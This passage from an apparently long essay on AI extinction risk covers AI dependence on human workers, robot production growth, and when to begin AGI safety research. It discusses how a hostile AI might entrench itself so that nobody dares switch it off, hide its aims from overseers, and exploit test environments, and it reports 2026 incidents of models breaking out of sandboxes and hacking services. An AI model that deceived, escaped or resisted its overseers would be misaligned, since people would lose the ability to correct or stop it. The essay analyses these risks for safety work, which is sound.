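But the Observatory's reply concludes that extinction would be easier only because it assumes the AI has already taken control. The AI would first have had to gain allies, money and computers without people stopping it, and there is still little evidence that AI could do that. RAND asked whether an AI could cause extinction starting from the world as it is. A reader can accept both answers and conclude that extinction would be very hard to cause in today's world, but that losing control of AI would remove most of the obstacles.

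### Extinction as a side effect

RAND assumed that an AI would cause extinction only if that was its objective. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks an AI could do so without being hostile to people. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

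People have driven other species extinct without trying to. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco and died out in the 1940s, after the city had spread over most of the dunes.

A rough calculation about heat shows how an AI's industry could do something similar to people. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If that rate doubled ten times:

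20 trillion watts × 2^10 ≈ 20,000 trillion watts

This is about a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and about ten times the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the energy came from nuclear reactors, the planet would become far too hot for people to grow food. Solar power would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight it used would have warmed the Earth anyway, but the panels would cover an enormous amount of land.

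Extinction of this kind requires no weapons, but it does require an industry about a thousand times the size of today's, so it is a danger only after the AI has built one and people can no longer object. It also depends on the AI being completely indifferent to people. People who like butterflies set aside reserves for them, and an AI that cared even slightly about people might leave them enough of the planet to live on. Soares and Byrnes both doubt that developers know how to make an AI care even that much.

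### Who would keep the power on?

If everybody died tomorrow, AIs would soon stop running. Power stations would run out of fuel or shut down after minor faults, and data centres would stop when their backup generators ran dry. An objection quoted in a reader discussion at Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, is that few if any robots are agile and dexterous enough to fix overhead power lines or underground cables. Chips would be even harder to replace. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and each contains more than 100,000 parts from a huge network of suppliers.

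Byrnes accepts that an AGI that killed people while it still needed them would be destroying itself. An AGI that could plan ahead would presumably know this, so it would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working. In his 2026 conversation with Shapira, he applied similar reasoning to today's systems. He thinks LLMs couldn't wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves, which he finds a little reassuring, but he said they might keep people as slaves, though he wasn't sure. He thinks the next kind of AI will be able to do every human job.

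He therefore expects an AGI to depend on people for a limited time, perhaps years rather than decades, and thinks it could use that time to entrench itself. For example, it might become so important to banks, hospitals and armies that nobody would dare turn it off, while encouraging companies to build machines that would eventually replace their workers.

An AI could depend on humans without obeying them, just as a farmer depends on his oxen without taking orders from them.

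Unlike oxen, people can work out what is happening and go on strike. If power workers and chip engineers refused to work, a hostile AI would be in serious trouble. But they would first have to know that the AI was hostile and agree on what to do about it, and cutting off its electricity would also cut off their own homes and hospitals. The AI's dependence on people gives them real bargaining power, but only until it can do without them.

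An AI might also be able to do without most of modern industry, which exists to feed, house, transport and entertain people. Suppose it started with 100,000 data-centre chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year:

100,000 × 0.9^20 ≈ 12,000 chips still working after 20 years

If Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computing a human brain does is right, 12,000 chips could run about 24,000 AIs as capable as people. Solar panels often last more than 20 years. An AI with a large solar farm, plenty of spare parts and some capable robots might therefore survive for a long time without a chip factory, and could use that time to try to build one.

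The failure rate is a guess, and so is the assumption that nothing else would go wrong. Chips need cooling, batteries wear out, and storms damage panels. The plan depends on robots that can handle all of this without help, so whether such robots exist matters more than the number of chips.

### Who would build the robots?

An AI might not have to build its robots secretly, because companies would want them too. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced how the leaders of AI companies think about AGI, makes the economic case in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He considers a world where one cent of electricity can do mental work that now costs hundreds of dollars. He expects that AIs would then work out how to control robots, and that companies would rush to build billions of these robots. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh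 Patel, he discussed what might happen after human-level AGI, including how AIs might take over.

Human workers could do the physical work until the robots were ready. The forecaster Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that he imagines superintelligent AIs directly operating the best of today's robots, perhaps after first coaching unskilled people through construction work by phone. He thinks there would be enormous pressure to do this, because whoever got a robot economy first would gain huge economic and military advantages.

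None of this requires anybody to want an AI takeover. For example, a factory owner who buys 500 robots because they are cheaper than staff also makes a hostile AI slightly less dependent on people.

### What robots can do now

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots installed in 2024 and forecast 575,000 for 2025. Most are mechanical arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed task, such as welding car doors. They can't go to another factory and repair its boiler.

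Humanoid robots are more flexible and much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, mostly Chinese models. In August 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), described production of the robots that would run an automated economy as still close to zero in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

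Prices are already low enough for much larger sales. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates how quickly a more capable robot could pay for itself if it cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour:

$30,000 ÷ $30 an hour = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of non-stop work

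Real robots would also need electricity, repairs and computing, and they might work more slowly than people. Even if all this made the payback time ten times as long, they would pay for themselves in little more than a year, and few factory owners would turn that down.

The more serious difficulty is that robots can't yet do most jobs. The best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, describes household robots designed to help with chores and attributes much of the recent progress to AI that combines vision with language. Such robots are still far from being able to do outdoor repairs such as replacing an electrical transformer in the rain.

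Binder thinks robot hardware is already good enough and that robots mainly lack intelligence. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two rigid metal fingers that have no sense of touch. An AI that could control such crude equipment as well as people do should be able to do the same skilled work.

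The examples show that hands don't have to be very good. But the people in these examples can also see, balance, and ask a colleague for a missing tool, and someone else repairs the machine when it breaks. Binder is probably right that an AGI would make existing robots much more useful, but this doesn't mean the robots could maintain themselves.

Military drones are already made in large numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 alone. People still build them, charge them, attach the explosives and usually steer them, but a growing number can follow a target by themselves at the end of a flight. If an AI controlled large numbers of drones, it could use them to threaten people or defend a data centre, but not to do industrial work such as running a copper mine.

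An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would find it harder to replace electricians than soldiers. Millions of simple flying weapons already exist, but hardly any robots could do an electrician's job. People who object that AI would need a robot army usually have soldiers in mind.

### How fast could robots multiply?

The number of robots could grow very quickly if robots built more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call their work a rough research note, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate how quickly. They expect three stages:

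1. AIs direct human workers and make them far more productive. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers. With today's physical technology, but with AI doing all the mental work, the robots and their factories could make a full copy of themselves about once a year.
3. Extremely small machines assemble products from tiny components, and growth becomes faster still.

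In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill even discuss the case for the number of robots doubling every week. Some organisms already reproduce that fast, so physics doesn't forbid it, but nobody has built a factory that comes close. Anyone who relies on weekly doubling is again assuming that an AI would invent something extraordinary.

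Binder reaches a similar estimate for the second stage by a different method. He starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, and adds robots and computer chips to the products the economy has to make. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together. With American production methods from 2017, output doubles about once a year. The doubling time is still well under two years after allowing for construction delays, and it hardly changes if the robots and chips are ten times as expensive.

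The economy grows so fast in this calculation because it can reinvest almost everything. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and a company has little reason to build a second factory if it can't find workers for it. An economy that could manufacture workers wouldn't face that shortage. Binder finds that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

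Suppose there were 10,000 capable robots, slightly fewer than the number of humanoids shipped in 2025, and an AI wanted a billion:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100,000

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 doublings

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time to reach 1 billion |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 33 years |
| 20 months | 28 years |
| 1 year | 17 years |
| 3 months | 4 years |
| 1 week | 4 months |

If the number of robots doubled every year, an AI that needed a billion of them to manage without people would depend on people for about 17 years. That is much longer than a few years, which seems to count against Byrnes.

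But the first doublings could be much faster than the later ones, because existing factories could make robots. Binder compares a humanoid to a car, since both are mostly metal, motors, batteries and electronics. He thinks production could go from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years. If there were 20 million after four years, reaching a billion would take another 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling a year the whole process would take less than ten years. An AI might also need far fewer than a billion. Byrnes's estimate of years rather than decades is therefore possible without new physics, but it assumes the AI can already control robots as well as a skilled person can.

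Several obstacles are missing from the doubling calculation:

- **Skills.** A billion robots that can only fold laundry couldn't keep a power station running.
- **Machine tools.** Factories need specialised equipment to make robots, and Binder says it is already in short supply.
- **Electricity.** He estimates that the supply would take about four years to double, then another two years to double again.
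- **Chips.** Each robot needs computing power, and robots would compete with data centres for it.
- **Raw materials.** Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without stopping growth, but companies often take more than ten years to open a new mine.
- **Repairs.** Robots wear out, and some of the new ones would have to replace them.
- **Opposition.** People can pass laws, refuse to sell land or blow up a factory.

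Binder has considered many of these. He calculates that replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. He admits that regulation would slow growth, although the summary of Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with him, says his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even with heavy regulation. He thinks a complete ban would fail because robots could be built in almost any country, and whichever country allowed them would become much richer.

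His answer to the problem of missing skills works less well for a hostile AI. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour, because everyone who used to do the other 19 tasks could do that one instead. But an AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to do the remaining task, which might be something essential, such as aligning the mirrors in a chip-making machine. The AI therefore couldn't safely get rid of people until it had automated everything it needed.

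Binder also expects the boom to bring more people into factories at first, while companies compete for builders and machinery. So for the first few years, an AI trying to become independent would need human workers more than ever.

The main disagreement is about how long this period would last. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra says AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

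Lee bases his view on years of writing about robots, especially self-driving cars, which have always taken longer than people expected. Cars drove themselves through a mock town in a US government contest in 2007, but the public couldn't hail one without a safety driver until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Driving is also just one of the thousands of jobs that an AI on its own would have to automate.

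Lee's history is the best available evidence about how slowly robots move from demonstrations to ordinary work. But human engineers developed those cars, and AGI would by definition be able to do engineering too. The history is therefore a good guide to the next few years but a weaker one to what would happen after AGI arrived. It is still a reason to doubt the shortest estimates, because even a brilliant engineer has to wait for parts to arrive and find out which ones break.

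If Lee is right, a hostile AGI built in the 2030s might need people for decades. People would then have more time to notice the danger and remove the AGI, though it could use that time to make them unwilling to consider removing it.

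## Whether to start safety work now or wait

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars. If it ever gets crowded, the people there will understand the problem much better than anyone on Earth does today, and they will have had plenty of warning.

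Ng could accept that AGI poses a real danger and still say this, if he thought people should deal with it later.

### The case for waiting

Later researchers will know what they are trying to make safe. An engineer in 1870 couldn't have written useful rules for inspecting jet engines. Nobody yet knows how the cortex learns, so anyone working on the safety of brain-like AGI now has to guess at much of the design. With even a weak version of the machine, researchers could test their ideas on it. They would probably have better tools too. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimated, it may also speed up safety research.

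Early safety work can go to waste. During the 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, spent years on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and trust its own conclusions. LLMs then became the dominant approach to AI, and very little of that mathematics applies to them directly.

Safety research can make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Christiano and others developed the method of training models on people's ratings partly because they wanted AI to do what people intend. The method helped turn language models into popular products, and the income from those products now pays for more powerful models.

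AI is already harming people through fraud and through biased decisions about jobs and loans. Money and attention devoted to a hypothetical machine can't also go to helping these people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that AI replacing humanity is the more serious threat, but he agrees that discrimination is happening now and needs urgent attention.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that until recently it was hard to design good AI policies, even if politicians had wanted them, because AI's radical effects hadn't appeared and nobody knew what form they would take.

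The most developed case against acting on guesses about superintelligence is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, which would give people time to find and correct faults. They still want governments to gather evidence and make society more resilient, for example by improving computer security, because those measures would help in many possible futures.

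This is good advice about AI that people adopt gradually, but slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes only if the worst mistakes happen after release and the early ones are small enough to recover from. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and no customer had ever used the model mainly responsible.

### Would people notice in time?

Dileep George, who founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins and later joined DeepMind, hopes to discover the cortex's learning algorithm and build AGI from it. He suggested in an interview that people will notice and adapt to any problems AI causes as it gradually develops. Byrnes, who replied in an open post, largely agrees with him about the technology, including that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether safety work can wait until problems appear.

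Byrnes thinks hardly anyone will pay attention to a new kind of AI for most of its development, because it will look unimpressive beside LLMs. George's work gets little attention even from other AI researchers. Byrnes expects people to notice only when the new algorithm starts to beat LLMs at language or control robots much better than existing software does. By then, he argues, its inventors will have solved nearly all of the hard scientific problems. He guesses that catastrophic danger might follow a couple of years later, or might already be present.

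The world has an enormous stock of chips, software and engineers from building LLMs, and companies could quickly switch them to a new brain-like algorithm. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AGI could go from knowing nothing to an adult's competence in months, because it could read faster than people and many copies could learn at once.

George could defend his view by citing 2026, when AI agents did cause relatively small disasters first and people noticed. But Byrnes expects a capable AGI to hide its aims, the way officers planning a coup obey orders until they expect to win.

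Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to the idea that a distant danger can wait. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. Almost everyone can see that this would be stupid, even though the arrival is decades away and the date is vague. Russell has also said that Ng's comparison would be better if people were already working to move the human race to Mars and hadn't considered what they would breathe.

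In the story, everybody knows the aliens are coming, which isn't true of AGI, and this difference favours Ng. But people can still choose how to build an AGI, whereas they can't change what the aliens are like, which favours Russell.

### How sure do people need to be?

Some people would wait to start safety work until someone shows that the danger is real. Byrnes complains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that many of them seem to want more than 99.9% confidence in a catastrophe before they will act to prevent it. He calls this a reversal of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. In his view, they ignore an enormous danger because there is a small chance that it isn't real.

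Yoshua Bengio (2024), another pioneer of neural networks, thinks there is a compelling basic case that the race to AGI could lead to danger, and that with so much at stake, people should want very strong evidence before they conclude there is nothing to worry about. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent investigation and some precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident humanity would survive.

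Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 1% came from. That is a fair question, because anyone can assign a 1% chance to almost any frightening story. Such a low threshold would be a terrible reason to ban a technology, but it is a much better reason to pay some people to find out whether the story is true. That research is cheap, and it would also be the quickest way to confirm Ng's view if he is right.

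### Steering towards a safer kind of AGI

Byrnes gives three reasons to begin safety work before AGI exists: early findings could affect which kind of AGI people build, nobody knows how long the research will take, and people are slow to agree.

Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in 2002 for the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Byrnes applies it to the order of discoveries, and would like George to work out how to give an AGI good motives before he works out how the cortex learns. Building a dangerous brain-like AGI requires only the second discovery, while building a safe one requires both. If George worked on motives first, he might lose the credit for being first, but he would lose nothing else in the end.

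Early research might also show that one route to AGI is much easier to make safe than another. That finding would be most useful before companies have spent billions on the harder one. The first large American civilian nuclear power station, which opened in 1957, used a water-cooled design that came from the navy's work on ship and submarine reactors. Similar designs later dominated the world market. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that they won because of this head start and may not have been the best choice.

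But researchers can only influence people who are willing to listen. Investors have already backed AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, although nobody has shown how to make either company's design safe. Studying how the brain produces motives may also reveal something about how it learns, so a careless researcher could speed up the development of brain-like AGI. This reason for starting early therefore supports some kinds of safety work and counts against others.

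### How long would the research take?

Whether there is time to wait depends on the date of AGI and on how long the safety research takes. The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 25 years from now, which happens to be Byrnes's range, and that the research takes 10 years. Then

chance of finishing in time = (25 − years until the research is finished) ÷ 20

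Start now: (25 − 10) ÷ 20 = 75%

Start in 5 years: (25 − 15) ÷ 20 = 50%

Start in 10 years: (25 − 20) ÷ 20 = 25%

Each year of delay lowers the researchers' chance of success by five percentage points. Waiting five years helps only if it shortens the research to less than five years, for instance because researchers will have a real system to test. If it shortened the research to four years, they would finish in year 9 instead of year 10, and their chance of success would rise from 75% to 80%.

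Other assumptions give very different answers:

| What changes | Start now | Start in 5 years | Start in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| The research takes 3 years | 100% | 85% | 60% |
| The research takes 20 years | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| AGI arrives 2 to 12 years from now | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| AGI arrives 25 to 45 years from now | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work in the first 5 years goes at half speed | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |

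Ng's comparison with Mars makes sense if AGI is at least 25 years away, because then nobody loses anything by waiting ten years. In 2015 it was reasonable to think AGI was that far away. It is much harder to be confident of that now, because several serious forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a few years.

The half-speed row covers the objection that early work is inefficient. Researchers who start now would do only two and a half years' worth of work in the first five years, but they would still finish two and a half years before those who waited. Even if the first five years were useless, they would finish at the same time as the others. If someone invented a much better method in year 5, they could adopt it too, unless they were too attached to their old ideas.

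Starting early rarely makes the research finish later, but it uses time and money that the researchers could have spent on other work. The case for waiting is therefore a good argument against moving most of the world's AI researchers to brain-like AGI safety now, but a poor argument against having a few dozen people work on it.

The assumption that the research takes 10 years is no more than a guess. Suppose it is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 20:

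Start now: (100% + 75% + 25%) ÷ 3 ≈ 67%

Start in 5 years: (75% + 50% + 0%) ÷ 3 ≈ 42%

The loss from waiting is still 25 percentage points, so in this case people don't need to know how long the research will take to see that delay does a lot of harm.

A little evidence suggests that the research will be slow. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) listed reward hacking, which is what the boat in the lagoon did, as one of five problems to solve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still lists it among the behaviours that will create increasingly serious risk. The problem remains even though researchers have had very capable systems to study for several years. This weakens a possible argument for waiting, which is that researchers made little progress because they started before they had the right systems to study.

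### How long does agreement take?

Even if someone proved that a popular design was unsafe, other people would have to read the proof, check it and give up projects they had worked on for years. Byrnes thinks it takes an extremely long time to get nearly everyone to agree about anything. In 1747, for example, the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to two sailors with scurvy, and they recovered faster than the ten he treated in other ways. The Royal Navy didn't issue lemon juice to all its sailors until 1795, partly because Lind never fully understood what he had found.

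Passing laws also takes years. Amodei points out in his essay on policy that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country full of geniuses in the time it can take Congress to act.

But some opinions changed quickly in 2026. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls on AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Legg, who works for a competitor, called the proposal "worth considering", according to CNA. Frightening events can evidently speed up agreement that there is a problem. They help less with agreement on a technical solution, because someone has to develop one first.

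### What is best done early

In a 2014 essay, "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk", the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people struggle to see clearly what a danger will look like when it is decades away, so an hour of detailed research is usually worth more when the danger is closer. Other things being equal, this favours Ng.

Ord then listed kinds of work that are better done early. It is easier to change the direction of a field before it has picked up speed. People who improve their own skills early can use them for longer. Someone who recruits two researchers now may have a large team later, because those two can train others. And some problems have many steps that people must do in order, so adding a thousand researchers at the last minute won't help.

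In his 2014 essay, Ord recommended that people spend the following decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving their abilities and recruiting, and do more of the detailed research in the decades after that. The first decade ended in 2024, so someone who fully agreed with the essay would have a good reason to begin detailed research now, especially if AGI is closer than most people expected in 2014.

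Long sequences of steps are probably the most important consideration in deciding when to start safety work on brain-like AGI. If researchers have to learn how human social drives work, then write code that imitates them, and then test whether the code works, each stage has to wait for the one before it.

### Reactors, bacteria and aeroplanes

People on both sides of this debate cite earlier technologies. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. Before there was any chain reaction to control, the team had installed control rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. One emergency rod hung from a rope, and a physicist stood next to it with an axe, ready to cut the rope. Three other people waited above the pile, ready to pour a cadmium solution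 over it.

Fermi's team designed control rods before starting their reactor, but by then they already knew what kind of reactor they were building. Physicists had discovered in 1939 that some neutrons emerge seconds after the atom splits, which makes the reaction slow enough for people to control. The team had also tested more than a dozen smaller piles that couldn't sustain a reaction. Their example is a strong reason to finish safety work before switching on an AGI, but a much weaker reason to begin it decades earlier. Designing the rods also required knowing that cadmium absorbs neutrons, and nobody has found anything comparable for an AGI's motives.

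In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions that matched the risk. For some experiments they recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued similar rules the following year.

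Asilomar shows that researchers can stop before anyone gets hurt. But the dangers turned out to be much smaller than feared, and the government later relaxed its rules, so those who prefer to wait can cite it as an example of early worry about the wrong thing. The pause was also unusually easy because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly anyone was making money from them, and the scientists wanted a delay of only months.

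Aviation is the best precedent for waiting, because some of its safety work would have been impossible in 1900, before airplanes existed. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners to carry paying passengers, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and changed the pressure inside it again and again until the cabin split. They concluded that the repeated strain of flying had weakened the metal, and manufacturers everywhere changed how they designed and tested aircraft.

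Engineers could learn from the Comet crashes because most people weren't on board and the wreckage couldn't interfere with the investigation. If an AGI took control permanently, nobody would be able to investigate. The Wright brothers also spent years learning to control gliders before they added an engine, rather than relying on accidents for everything. Several of their rivals concentrated on getting more power during that time.

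The same history shows that accidents often decline as a technology matures, but only because somebody investigates each accident and changes something. A falling average is also weak evidence of how bad the worst accident could be. Even if flying became safer every year, a single aircraft could still kill everybody, if such a machine were possible.

Chernobyl shows that finding a solution to a safety problem is not enough to prevent an accident. By 1986, engineers had been using control rods for more than 40 years. The rods in the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had graphite tips, so inserting them from their highest position briefly increased the power before reducing it. Engineers saw and reported this in 1983 at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania, but nobody fixed the rods at Chernobyl. During a test on 26 April 1986, the operators pulled out almost all of the rods, against the rules,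 and disabled several safety systems. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power rose and the reactor exploded.

In the timing example, starting now rather than in five years adds 25 percentage points to the chance of having a solution when AGI arrives. If there were only a 50% chance that the builders would use it, the gain would fall to 12.5 points. That is still a lot, but because the gain depends on builders using the solution, some of the early work should go into making it cheap and easy enough for careless people to adopt.

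### "We'll stop if it looks dangerous"

Many people see no need to hurry because they expect AI companies to stop if their systems start to look dangerous. In 2026 several companies stopped at least some of their work, so there is now some evidence about what happens.

After the July attack, in which its agents also hacked four other services, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company said the new precautions had caused great cost and delay. It estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing as the models themselves used.

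In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models again and used AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart three weeks later. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports.

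Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic and several other leading companies also signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police themselves.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, which makes it the best example so far of a company slowing down before it had to. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models but continued smaller-scale research. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company began moving more than 100 people to safety, security and related work, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied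 by January.

These pauses cost money, and the companies deserve some credit for them. People who claimed that no AI company would ever slow down voluntarily were wrong. But the pauses were also short:

2 weeks + 11 days + 6 weeks = 67 days

In the timing example, delaying AGI by one year adds five percentage points to the chance that the research will finish in time. If each of the three pauses had delayed AGI everywhere by its full length, together they would have added less than one point. They probably added even less, because each affected only one company.

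Competition explains much of this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With leads that short, a six-week pause is a substantial sacrifice. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.

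Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants laws that would let regulators block models that become more capable without becoming safer. On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). These were still proposals at the start of December. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

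A company can stop only when it knows there is something to worry about. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and that Google didn't disclose this until September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Other companies could have checked their own tests much sooner if they had known.

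The pauses of 2026 also involved a few famous companies with huge data centres. Byrnes suspects a brain-like AGI might run on a gaming graphics card. If he is right, a small team could build such an AGI without anybody asking them to stop.

And a pause is useful only if people have something to do with the time. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei makes the same point and wants companies to spend the time on better security, alignment, testing and ways of understanding what happens inside models. Most of the work OpenAI described doing during its pauses was repairing test environments and improving its monitoring. Engineers can do much of that in 11 days, but they can't discover how to give an AGI decent motives that quickly. A short pause might be long enough to apply a promising idea if it had already been through years of testing. People who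 rely on stopping later therefore have more reason than anyone to want the research to start now.

### If humanity is doomed anyway

After reading about the race between AI companies, some people decide that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, so safety research is pointless. This would follow only if they were almost certain that nothing could change the outcome. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 90%, as Byrnes reportedly does, can still hope to make it 89%. With eight billion people alive:

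8 billion × 0.01 = 80 million

That is 80 million lives on average, from a change that most people would hardly notice in a forecast.

Amodei is far more optimistic than Byrnes, but he makes a similar point in his November essay. He says the chance that building AI ends in disaster depends on what the builders and governments do, so it was a mistake to think of it as fixed. Byrnes's forecast rests partly on his expectation that they will do too little.

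## Choosing safety work that can be done before AGI exists

People who start safety work now could easily spend years on a project that turns out not to matter. Byrnes begins the December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research* with a saying that people should be less afraid of failing than of "succeeding at something that doesn't really matter." Below it he quotes a reworked joke from the series *The Good Place*, in which a character hopes to get a mythical animal. In the reworked version, the animal is a way of reducing the danger from AI that would definitely do more good than harm.

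Nobody can try out a safety project on a brain-like AGI yet, but four checks can rule out a lot of bad choices:

1. Does the project depend on details that nobody knows yet? Work on what to reward assumes only that the AGI will learn from rewards. A plan to adjust one particular layer of its network is useless if it has no layers.
2. Would it help with more than one kind of AGI? LLMs might get there first, or the first AGI might be a mixture of designs.
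3. Would it help people build a dangerous AGI more than it helped them make one safe?
4. How would anyone know that it had failed? If the only test is to switch on an AGI and see what happens, the project needs another test.

The timing example from the previous section can show why the third check matters. In that example, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 25 years from now, the safety research takes 10 years, and the chance of finishing in time is 75%. Suppose that a discovery about motives shortens the safety research by two years and brings AGI forward by six months, while a discovery about learning does the reverse:

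Discovery about motives: (24.5 − 8) ÷ 20 = 82.5%

Discovery about learning: (23 − 9.5) ÷ 20 = 67.5%

Safety researchers would learn something useful from either discovery, but the one about learning would leave them less likely to finish in time.

### Designing reward functions

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly study how a system learns, and often take the reward as given because a game comes with a score. Byrnes wants a research field devoted to the reward itself. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the revised series ends by making this a priority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, also treats defining a system's purpose as a separate topic from building the system and checking that it works.

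Companies may soon need the answers. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested that an AI could help someone get fitter by learning from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, while the user's feedback adjusted what counted as success. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently capable system would learn to manipulate the user.

He thinks that a safe reward function would probably have to depend on what the AGI is thinking as well as what it does. Suppose an AGI gains 1 unit of reward by telling a lie, has a 1% chance of getting caught, and loses 50 units if that happens:

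1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

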